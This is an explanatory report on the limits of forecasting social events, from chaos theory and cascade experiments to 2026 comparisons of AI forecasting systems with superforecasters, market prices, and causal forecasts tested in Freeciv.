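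The result seems to hold beyond American teenagers. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) repeated the ranked version with 2,930 older and more international participants, and social influence again made success more unequal and less predictable. The worlds differed less this time, perhaps because these participants listened to twice as many songs and so were more likely to hear the good ones. In another follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers secretly reversed the popularity ranking, and most songs that falsely appeared popular or unpopular became so over time.

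Salganik, Dodds and Watts argue that learning more about the songs or the participants could not remove this kind of unpredictability. They are right if they mean learning the quality of the songs and the tastes of the group. A forecaster who also knew each visitor's tastes and the order of their arrival could presumably have done better, but nobody has such information about a real market.

### How far a post will spread

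Martin and colleagues looked for the same kind of limit in a real system. They tried to predict how often users would share a link on Twitter, using 852 million posts from February 2015. They trained the models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. The best R² was 0.42, or 0.48 for the posts with complete information. A single variable, how widely the user's earlier posts had spread, predicted sharing almost as well as all the others together. Models that used only information about the content had an R² below 0.05.

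The researchers simulated the spread of posts through an artificial network of 7 million users to find out how well a perfect forecaster could do. Each time a user shared a post, each of that user's contacts had a fixed chance of sharing it too. They started the same post from the same user 1,000 times. Differences between those runs came only from chance, so the researchers could calculate the R² of a forecaster who knew both the user and how contagious the post was.

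When all posts were equally contagious, the ceiling on R² was about 0.93 in the settings most like Twitter. When contagiousness varied by just 15% around its average, the ceiling fell to 0.60, probably because the most contagious posts spread much further and less predictably. Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge also made predictions much less accurate. In one version with equally contagious posts, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in estimating contagiousness rose from 20% to 30%.

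Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit is not far above what their models achieved. Their estimate is rough because the simulation leaves out tight groups of friends and people's limited attention, among other things. The models also had little information about what the posts said beyond the website, its category and a topic guessed from the title. Today's language models can process the posts themselves and might better predict which ones will spread. Chance variation would still limit their accuracy, because it remains even when a forecaster knows everything about the post and the user.

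### Pinball and the prediction horizon

In the simulated network, chance entered at every step. Chaotic systems can be unpredictable even if they follow exact rules with no chance in them at all. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, demonstrates this with a simplified pinball machine. A ball moves without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm and at least L = 5 cm from the next. The calculation compares two balls that start on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart:

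1. The balls hit the same disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, they meet its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R.
2. Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived. This doubles the difference, so the two paths now diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R.
3. When the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least (2L/R) × d apart, which is 5d.

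The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it reaches 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the centre of a disk, the other misses it. Quantum mechanics rules out a much smaller starting uncertainty, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed and direction less certain. Nobody could therefore predict the path for more than about 12 bounces, with any camera or computer.

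Even if much better measurement were possible, it would help little. Because the error grows fivefold with each bounce, measuring a million times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about 8.6 bounces (ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln 5).

The same reasoning gives a general rule. In a chaotic system, a small initial error δ₀ grows on average to δ₀e^(λt) after time t, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the size of the range of possible outcomes. Setting δ₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

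T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀)

The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so every tenfold improvement adds the same amount of time, (ln 10)/λ. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) gives the example of a simple chaotic equation where measuring the starting state a million times more precisely extended the horizon from 49 seconds to 74.

For the weather, even this rule may be too optimistic. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in clouds, which grow faster than errors in whole storms. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) gives a simplified example in which a weather model can predict seven days ahead. Doubling its resolution adds three and a half days, doubling it again adds half as much, and so on, so the model can never predict more than 14 days ahead. When Palmer wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid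 motion have this property. But Selz and Craig report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that in simulations, tiny disturbances affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

Meteorologists can at least tell when a forecast is unreliable. They run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points, and if the results soon diverge, they know the weather is currently unpredictable.

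### Whether societies are chaotic

There are no agreed equations of motion for a society, so nobody can calculate its Lyapunov exponent or say after how many months politics becomes unpredictable. The horizon rule also assumes that all the error comes from measuring the starting point badly, whereas in a society new disturbances such as inventions and epidemics keep arriving. But many small disturbances die out because people correct them, as when a shop that runs out of bread orders more the next day.

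AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds some of the clearest evidence of social chaos in traffic flow. Some researchers have also reported chaos in financial markets, but it is hard to distinguish from noise, and traders who found a pattern would exploit it until it disappeared. Historians still disagree about whether one person can have a lasting effect on history, which is roughly the question of whether societies are sensitive to small changes.

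In Music Lab, small early differences between worlds grew, but the growth had roughly levelled off by the end of the experiments. So societies can amplify small events without being chaotic in the way the pinball machine is.

Societies depend on chaotic systems, such as the weather. If the result of a close election depends on whether it rains on polling day, nobody can predict it with confidence months ahead, however well they understand the voters. The same applies to a harvest that a single storm could ruin.

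Forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict its path, as Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a paper on whether chaos would also limit a superintelligent AI. Beyond about ten days, for example, historical averages for a place predict its weather better than a simulation does. This works only if the statistics stay the same. Some chaotic systems switch unpredictably between different kinds of behaviour, which makes past averages unreliable.

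### When totals are predictable

Individual differences cancel out in a total unless something like a recession affects many people at once, and even a weak link of this kind matters a great deal. If each of n outcomes has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The variance shrinks towards zero as n grows if outcomes are independent (ρ = 0), but it never falls below ρσ² if they are positively correlated. Suppose a million people each have a 15% chance of having a child. If their outcomes are independent, the share who do will almost always be within 0.1 percentage points of 15%. If the correlation between any two people is just 0.01, the 95% range widens to about seven points either way, the same as for 100 independent people.

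Averages are also unreliable when a distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases dominate the average. Suppose that one post in 1,000 is a hit that gets 10,000 shares, and all the others get one. A random sample of 1,000 posts has a 37% chance of containing no hits, for a total of 1,000 shares, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, for a total above 20,000. The total is hard to predict even though the posts are independent. Real Twitter data are similarly lopsided. Fewer than 3% of the posts that Martin and colleagues studied were shared by ten or more people.

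In Music Lab, the overall pattern of success was more predictable than the success of individual songs. Success was more unequal in every world with ranked lists than in any world with random order, so someone who knew how the website presented the songs could have predicted roughly how unequal success would be, but not which songs would win. When Salganik and Watts brought in older participants, inequality in the ranked worlds stayed about the same, but many songs changed rank.

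The average across the eight worlds was also a fairly good guide to which songs people liked when they chose independently. An official can't take such an average for a country, because a country has only one history. A model may correctly predict the average result across many possible histories and still be far off about the one that happens.

### Limits on any forecaster

Learning error comes from the limits of present data and methods. More cases, better models or better theories can reduce it, although the number of people in the world limits the number of cases. Missing questions and coarse answers are also limits of present data. A survey could have recorded Lola's helpful relatives or the fights in Hennessey's home, and a forecaster with richer records might have made better predictions for both. Such data could in principle be collected, though cost and privacy may prevent it.

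More data could make some later events easier to predict, but not others. If Bella's father died of an illness that a doctor could have detected when she was nine, medical data might have made his death less of a surprise. If he died in an accident that depended on a few seconds' difference in traffic, no realistic data from six years earlier would have helped. Forecasters can also improve some predictions by waiting. In Music Lab or on Twitter, early success tends to bring more success, so a forecast made after the first few hundred choices would be much better than one made at the start. But it would come too late for anyone who had to decide beforehand which song to release.

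The limit on the pinball machine applies to any intelligence, since it follows from the geometry of the disks and the physics of measurement. The two-week limit on detailed weather forecasts probably applies to any intelligence too. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for societies, and the ceilings in the Twitter and birth simulations hold only for forecasters with the information those simulations assume. Still, some social events depend on the weather or on other processes that amplify tiny differences, and even a perfect forecaster could give only a probability for those events if the forecast were made early enough.

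## How accurately AI systems forecast political, economic and social events

An AI system's accuracy in forecasting public events is hard to judge without knowing how well people and simple statistical models do on similar questions. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) ran two tournaments in which teams of social scientists made monthly forecasts about subjects they study, such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as the historical average or a straight line through the past data, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

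Researchers forecast more accurately if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and relied on earlier data. But the average team did no better than a trend line, which fits Tetlock's earlier finding that political experts had trouble beating simple models.

Simple rules are also hard to beat in forecasting armed conflict, because wars tend to last. Suppose 20 of 200 countries are at war, and next month one of them makes peace and another country goes to war. A rule that predicts no change will be right about 198 countries, or 99% of them. But it will miss the new war, which governments would most want to know about.

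Crowds of practised forecasters are a tougher standard. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reported on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, though they were systematically off in some highly consequential areas. Some of these platforms are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A price of 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies a 30% chance of the event. Researchers therefore compare AI forecasters with superforecasters and market prices.

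### How an AI forecaster works

A language model by itself forecasts current events poorly, because its knowledge stops where its training data end. Developers therefore build larger systems around language models. One of the most successful is Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) outlines. Cassi generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves up-to-date material, and filters out whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts from what remains, and another language model analyses their reasoning and gives the final probability.

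The investment firm Bridgewater has published much more detail about a similar system. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, explain how it answers a question:

1. Ten copies of a language model research the question separately. Each one decides what to search for, reads the results and uses them to choose its next search.
2. Each copy gives a probability and its reasoning.
3. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the ten and runs more searches to settle them, for example to check how often similar events have happened before.
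4. If the supervisor rates its confidence in a revised forecast as high, the system uses that forecast. Otherwise it uses the average of the ten.
5. A formula moves the result further away from 50%.

The researchers tested these parts on 498 questions that superforecasters and members of the public had answered in 2024.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| AI without search | 0.1230 |
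| AI with search, one forecast | 0.1182 |
| AI with search, average of ten | 0.1140 |
| The same with a supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Full system, with the final formula | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.1110 |
| General public (median) | 0.1451 |

Earlier researchers found that search did not help language models to forecast. Alur and colleagues suggest that those searches were too crude. When they had the model write three queries in advance and used the weaker of their two search tools, its Brier score (lower is better) barely improved, from 0.1230 to 0.1217. Search matters most for recent news. In August 2025 the researchers tested the system on prediction markets that were still open, 64 of which closed within days. It scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

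Averaging helps because the Brier score, where lower is better, squares the errors. Suppose one copy forecasts 50% and another forecasts 90%. If the event happens, their scores are 0.25 and 0.01, or 0.13 on average, but the average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the two score 0.53 on average and the 70% forecast scores 0.49.

The supervisor's extra searches were essential. When the researchers asked a language model to combine the ten forecasts without further searches, it scored 0.1168, worse than a plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

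The final formula corrects a habit of hedging. Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, which Alur and colleagues think is probably a side effect of training on human feedback. The formula, a form of Platt scaling, multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3:

ln(p_new ÷ (1 − p_new)) = √3 × ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The correction leaves 50% unchanged, but turns 70% into 81% and 90% into 98%. It improves the Brier score only if the model's forecasts were too close to 50%. A forecast of 70%, for example, scores better after the correction if such events happen more than about 76% of the time. Because the same correction can improve people's forecasts, the researchers also applied it to the superforecasters, using the multiplier that worked best for them. The AI system still had a slightly better score.

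When an AI system is tested on past events, its searches can return information published after the forecast date. For example, a search for analysis of Google's share price "before July 2024" may return a page updated in December. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of their search results revealed later information. When they removed every suspicious result, the Brier score of a version of the system without the last two steps changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, so leaks probably don't explain the system's success.

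### The results of 2026

The most widely quoted comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent events in conflicts. The other half are "market questions", which come from forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the institute announced that several systems were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall, and that Cassi had become the first named system to rank above them on market questions.

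"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested whether it could rule out equal accuracy, and the p-value for Cassi was 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Results like those would also be unsurprising if the superforecasters were still slightly better.

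The Metaculus Cup, which the forecasting platform Metaculus runs every season, is closer to an open competition. Each Cup has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. An AI system from the start-up Preseen came third in spring 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By September an AI had won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). With so few questions, winning any one Cup takes a good deal of luck. But luck is a less convincing explanation for AI systems holding five of the top ten places in August, before the summer Cup ended (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

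Much of this success comes from the systems built around the models. Metaculus enters its own simpler bots, which combine a general-purpose model with a news search. In the spring Cup, the best of these came 33rd of the 54 forecasters who answered most of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

Metaculus also runs a separate series of tournaments in which ten professional forecasters and many bots answer the same questions in the same season. It compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots:

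| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of zero means that the bots and the professionals did equally well. The scale is logarithmic, so −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did (for example, 57% instead of 70%). At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

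The professionals still did better as individuals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters a lot, since the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08. An agency that bought an AI forecaster without checking its record could easily get one much worse than the professionals.

The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. The best recent evidence is therefore Metaculus's summer comparison, in which people and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time. It suggests that the best systems are now about as accurate as the best people on this kind of question. Like ForecastBench, it mostly tests plain forecasts, so it provides little evidence about conditional or causal ones.

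### What a score of 69 means

ForecastBench's index gives a score of 50 for answering 50% every time and 100 for perfect foresight. According to Harford, the scores for September 2026 were 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special preparation. The best human forecasters are therefore closer to 50 than to 100.

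It is hard to tell from the index how often such a forecaster is wrong. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who answers either 89% or 11% to every question would score about 69 and be on the wrong side about one time in nine. That accuracy is useful to an official who makes many decisions of similar importance, because most of them will turn out as expected, but it is much less reassuring for a single decision about going to war.

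Superforecasters' squared error is about 30% lower than ordinary people's, although the difference looks small on the index. Some of the remaining error is irreducible, so a score well short of 100 doesn't prove that better forecasters are possible. Nobody knows what the best possible forecaster would score on these questions, but AI systems may well overtake the superforecasters.

Scores are also only meaningful when comparing forecasters on the same date. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in 2024. The index adjusts for difficulty, and the newer questions in the pool were harder.

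### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project, has made the most detailed objections to the claim of parity. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its points are sound.

The superforecasters on ForecastBench answered their questions once, in July 2024, while the AI systems have been answering new ones and improving since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (July 2026) adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. In the company's paid work, they discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment's earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says that about eight people answered each ForecastBench question, under severe time pressure, while even a basic commercial job uses at least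 16.

The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. To make scores from different questions comparable, it estimates how hard each question was, using the market's own error as the measure for market questions. This could be unfair if the human forecasters happened to get questions on which markets are easier or harder to beat. Dominus found that correcting for the mix of questions would improve the superforecasters' result by 0.0006 on the Brier scale, which is far too little to matter.

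The Bridgewater test avoids the problem of different questions, because its system answered the same ones as the superforecasters. Metaculus doesn't rely on old human forecasts. In both, AI and human forecasters performed about equally well, so the age of the human forecasts can't be the main reason for ForecastBench's result. The objection about teamwork is harder to dismiss, because none of these comparisons tests an AI against superforecasters who can argue with each other for weeks, and the Good Judgment Project's experiments showed that teams do better than individuals.

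Good Judgment's own recent results are also inconclusive. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* gives superforecasters an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket, a large prediction market. (Both figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted.) The superforecasters gave Democrats a higher chance of winning than Polymarket did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four. But a national swing affects every race at once, so 16 races on one night provide much less evidence than 16 unrelated events. The comparison also didn't include an AI forecaster.

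### Questions built from data series

A typical dataset question is whether a figure such as an interest rate or a share price will be higher on a certain date. These questions suit computers because a model can answer them by looking up how often the figure has risen over similar periods in the past. Developers also know which data series the questions come from, so they can train models for them. ForecastBench's questions about armed conflict are dataset questions. Its leaderboard combines them with questions about share prices and other series into one dataset score, so a high score doesn't show that a system can anticipate a war.

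Good Judgment argues that many market questions, which ought to be a better test of judgement, are really dataset questions too. It cites one on whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and another on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

AI systems have also done well on the elections and military crises in the Metaculus Cup, which partly answers this objection. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, thought in 2025 that language models could not compete on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. He thinks people often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long, and that a machine doesn't need this shortcut. Preseen's system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question in the Cup, it read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election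 board.

This advantage depends on relevant information having been written down. Results from Ethiopian constituencies exist but are tedious to collect, whereas no document records what a general will do if the president orders troops to fire on a crowd. The current contests include both kinds of question but don't report separate scores for them, so they can't show how much accuracy falls when evidence is thin.

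### Leaning on market prices

On every ForecastBench market question, forecasters can see the market price from ten days before their answers are due. A system could do quite well by copying it. According to the benchmark's managers, quoted in Good Judgment's April article, GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, did almost exactly this. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

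Dominus measured how much these prices improve AI forecasts. ForecastBench runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. In August 2026, their typical index score was 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, and three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no higher.

A stricter test compared the forecasts with the newer market price from the day they were due. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than this price. Cassi and the superforecasters did better, but in 527 tests, a few forecasters will look good by luck. After a standard correction for this, no forecaster had demonstrably beaten the market.

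Dominus argues that the correction is too harsh for Cassi and the superforecasters, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Taken separately, both results would be significant (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out because it topped the same leaderboard.

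There is better evidence that AI systems can forecast independently. On the 76 market questions in the Bridgewater test, the market price had a Brier score of 0.096. The AI system did better without seeing the price, scoring 0.085 before its last two steps. Alur and colleagues had blocked it from visiting the main prediction markets. With the price, its score improved to 0.075. So the system's forecasts and the market price each contained information missing from the other.

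Busier markets were harder for the AI system to beat. On 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology from markets with substantial trading, the market price scored 0.111 and the AI system 0.126 (lower is better). The best combination gave about two-thirds of the weight to the market and one-third to the AI. It scored 0.106, better than either alone, so an official with access to a busy market should use both.

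The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions with the market's and found them no better and no worse. According to a summary of the test by Good Judgment, a forecasting company, the system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. The company says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market put the chance in the low 90s and the AI at first put it below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast of 100% is weak evidence of better judgement, because an overconfident forecaster would have made it too.

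Governments mostly need forecasts on questions that no prediction market covers, such as whether a particular ministry's reform will cause a strike. An AI system whose score depends on market prices will probably do worse on these questions than the leaderboard suggests. Systems that do their own research may lose less accuracy. They could also be useful where there is no market because the alternative, a team of superforecasters, would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, as Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

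### Long horizons and rare events

Nearly all the evidence comes from short-term questions. According to Metaculus, all 297 scored questions in its spring tournament resolved between January and May 2026. ForecastBench includes questions that look ahead anywhere from a week to ten years, but most of those resolved so far cover short periods. Ten-year forecasts will take ten years to score fully, and by then the systems that made them will be long out of date.

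Accuracy very likely falls for events further in the future, but no published comparison shows how quickly it falls for AI systems, or whether they are more or less accurate than people at forecasting five years ahead. AI systems that match people at forecasting a few months ahead may not match them a decade ahead.

Rare events pose a different problem because the usual scores barely penalize mistakes about them. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is worse than the best possible one by (p − q)². If a coup has a 3% chance and the forecaster says 1%, the forecast understates the danger threefold, but the penalty is only 0.0004. The gap between the Bridgewater system's score and the superforecasters' score was eight times as large and still not statistically significant.

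Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem unless there are a great many cases. If a forecaster gives 100 unrelated events a 1% chance each and the true chance is 3%, there is about a one-in-five probability that no more than one will happen, which would make the forecasts look well calibrated.

The formula that corrects hedging could make this worse. It turns a forecast of 3% into 0.24%. That is an improvement if the model's forecasts are too high for events that almost never happen. If 3% was right, the corrected forecast leaves out most of the risk, and an average score over hundreds of ordinary questions would barely reflect the error. A government that wants warnings of coups, wars or financial crises would need to look at the uncorrected probabilities as well.

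### Political upheaval

In a stable country, past elections and polls are a good guide to the next election, but they are less useful when parties collapse or an army changes sides. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing. People also learn from the past, so they would have an advantage only if they were quicker to notice that it no longer applies.

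Good Judgment gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023, when futures markets swung sharply towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The company's superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. An AI that relied on market prices would presumably have followed the market. But Good Judgment chose the example itself, and no one has yet published a systematic comparison of people and AI systems during political or financial crises.

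Forecasts about AI provide some evidence that politics is harder to predict than technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay that described the next five years in detail. Most of the essay's technical predictions held up. It predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, then AI agents, and it was about right on the size of the largest training runs in 2024. Its political and cultural predictions were less accurate. It predicted a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological camps, but neither came about as described. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has been roughly on track technically, but it wrongly predicted that China would bring its AI companies together under central control by mid-2026.

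Nardo's explanation is that you can often predict technical progress by extending a line on a graph, but there is no such line for how the public will react to an accident or whether two governments will negotiate. Two scenarios by people from the same small field are weak evidence for a general rule, and the forecasters were human. Still, an AI system that relies on base rates would face the same difficulty when there is no steady trend to extend.

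### AI progress

Most forecasters have misjudged even the technical trends. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, that year. In November AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) recorded the announcement by a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's model Claude.

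One surprise of this kind is compatible with good calibration, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. The errors suggest a real bias because they keep going in the same direction. But a long list of them is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because they are not independent. If forecasters misjudge how quickly models are improving, they will be wrong about mathematics, programming and science at once. Alexander mentions that some experts don't think there is a problem at all.

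Alexander's and Nardo's accounts differ because they describe different people. Nardo credits a small group of AI specialists who took steep trends seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. Alexander writes about general forecasters, who usually start from how often similar things have happened before. That method works well for elections and interest rates, but it gives low probabilities to unprecedented events, and recent AI progress has consisted largely of these.

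This bias can affect forecasts on other subjects. A five-year forecast of employment, tax revenue or the balance of military power depends partly on what AI will be able to do by then. If a forecaster underestimates how fast AI will improve, the errors in all of these forecasts will be correlated, and averaging many copies of the same system will not remove them.

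## Whether AI can say what a policy would do

An official deciding on a law needs a causal forecast, an estimate of the difference the law itself would make. AI systems have matched superforecasters mainly on plain forecasts, and a system can be good at those and still give misleading advice. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes a case in its article *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. It asked the language model Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that an event caused by AI would do more than a billion dollars of damage. The model answered 62% when told to assume that US lawmakers paused the training of advanced AI before the end of 2026, and 8% when told to assume that they didn't.

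The model forecast that a disaster was about eight times as likely with a pause as without one. It gave a pause only a 1.5% chance, and its explanation was that lawmakers would pass one so quickly only after a major shock, which would probably have caused damage too. The answers are reasonable as conditional forecasts, but they don't show whether a pause would itself make a disaster more likely, so they don't help an official decide whether to vote for one.

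### The economy before the election

Alexander explains the problem with an election. A bad economy can bring the opposition to power and then continue into the next year, so that the opposition appears to have caused it. Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose there are 100 elections, half of them held in a bad economy:

| Economy before the election | Winner | Elections | Bad economy the next year |
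|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Opposition | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Bad | Government | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Good | Opposition | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Good | Government | 40 | 8 (20%) |

The economy is bad after 25 of the opposition's 50 wins and after 15 of the government's 50. The correct conditional forecasts of a bad economy are therefore 50% if the opposition wins and 30% if the government does. A voter who wants a good economy would seem to have a strong reason to keep the government.

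Within each half of the table, however, the opposition does better by ten points. To get the causal forecast, you take the risk under each party separately for bad and good starting conditions, and weight both by how common those conditions are overall:

P(bad | do(opposition)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

P(bad | do(government)) = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%

The "do" means that someone puts the party in power whatever the economy is like. The opposition is 10 points better, but the conditional forecasts made it look 20 points worse.

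This adjustment gives the right answer only if nothing besides the earlier economy affects both the election and the later economy. If a war also affects both, the forecaster has to adjust for the war too. But the forecaster must not adjust for things the winner changes, such as taxes after the election, because they are part of how the election affects the economy.

### Getting a causal answer from an AI forecaster

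Alexander suggests that AI could make such adjustments on a scale that people can't. Ten yes-or-no background facts give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a team of human forecasters but manageable for a machine. At least one company already does something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works.

The forecasts would also have to be consistent with each other. In the example, the overall chance of a bad economy has to be 40%, the average of 50% and 30%, because each side wins half the elections. Language models often break rules of this kind. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of logically connected events in stock-market data, and calculated how much guaranteed money someone could make by betting against the answers. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical connections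 and could increase tenfold when the question included irrelevant details. *Latent Coherence* (2026) found that seven leading models differed about 4.5-fold in how well they obeyed the rule, and that persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the answer was wrong. An agency could at least use such checks to decide which forecasts to distrust.

FutureSearch takes a simpler approach. It tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome under each option, including how other people would react. The company says this works if the decision belongs to a specific person who supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the choice. A charity choosing whether to fund an applicant meets these conditions, but a parliament usually doesn't, because it has many members and can repeal its laws. As evidence, the company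 says that the forecaster's reasoning looks sound, but it doesn't compare the forecasts with what the grants achieved.

### Replaying history in Freeciv

According to Alexander, who spoke to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, the institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander consulted think AI is still worse at conditional forecasts than the best superforecasters, and they expect gradual improvement. A new benchmark should give a better measure within a few months.

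For causal forecasts, the institute uses Freeciv, a free computer game in which rival civilisations found cities, trade and fight. A researcher can save a game, change one thing and play on, and so observe both of the outcomes that a causal forecast compares. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, describe the first trials:

1. The game runs to turn 60, and the forecaster gets a report on every civilisation's cities, money, technology and recent history.
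2. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing in the copy. They either turned a civilisation into a republic or gave it 500 pieces of gold.
3. The forecaster predicts what will happen, once without knowing of the change and once knowing it.
4. The altered game continues, and the researchers score both forecasts against the result.

A model can make some use of being told about a change and still forecast the altered world badly. All nine models in the trials did better on average when told of the change, but the gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062. In a further check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with a meaningless one, so conditional wording alone didn't worsen its forecasts. When the condition was the real change to a republic, its score was 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

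The models tested date from late 2025 or earlier, and Lee and colleagues call these trials demonstrations. Newer models may already do much better. But success in Freeciv would only partly carry over to politics, because the game's computer-run civilisations follow fixed rules, whereas people can change their behaviour when a government changes its policy.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a regularity estimated under one policy can vanish under another, because people change their expectations. The standard example concerns inflation. Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is as high as people expect, and that each point of unexpected inflation lowers it by half a point, because prices rise faster than wages and employers hire more:

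unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years the central bank aims at 2% inflation. People expect 2%, and actual inflation varies a little around it. The data from those years will fit a simpler equation:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

An adviser who knew only this second equation would say that 6% inflation would cut unemployment to 3%. It might do so at first. But once workers expect 6% and bargain for higher wages, unemployment returns to 5%, and the country is left with the inflation. The second equation made excellent forecasts for as long as nobody tried to exploit it. (People may also react to a published forecast even if no policy changes.)

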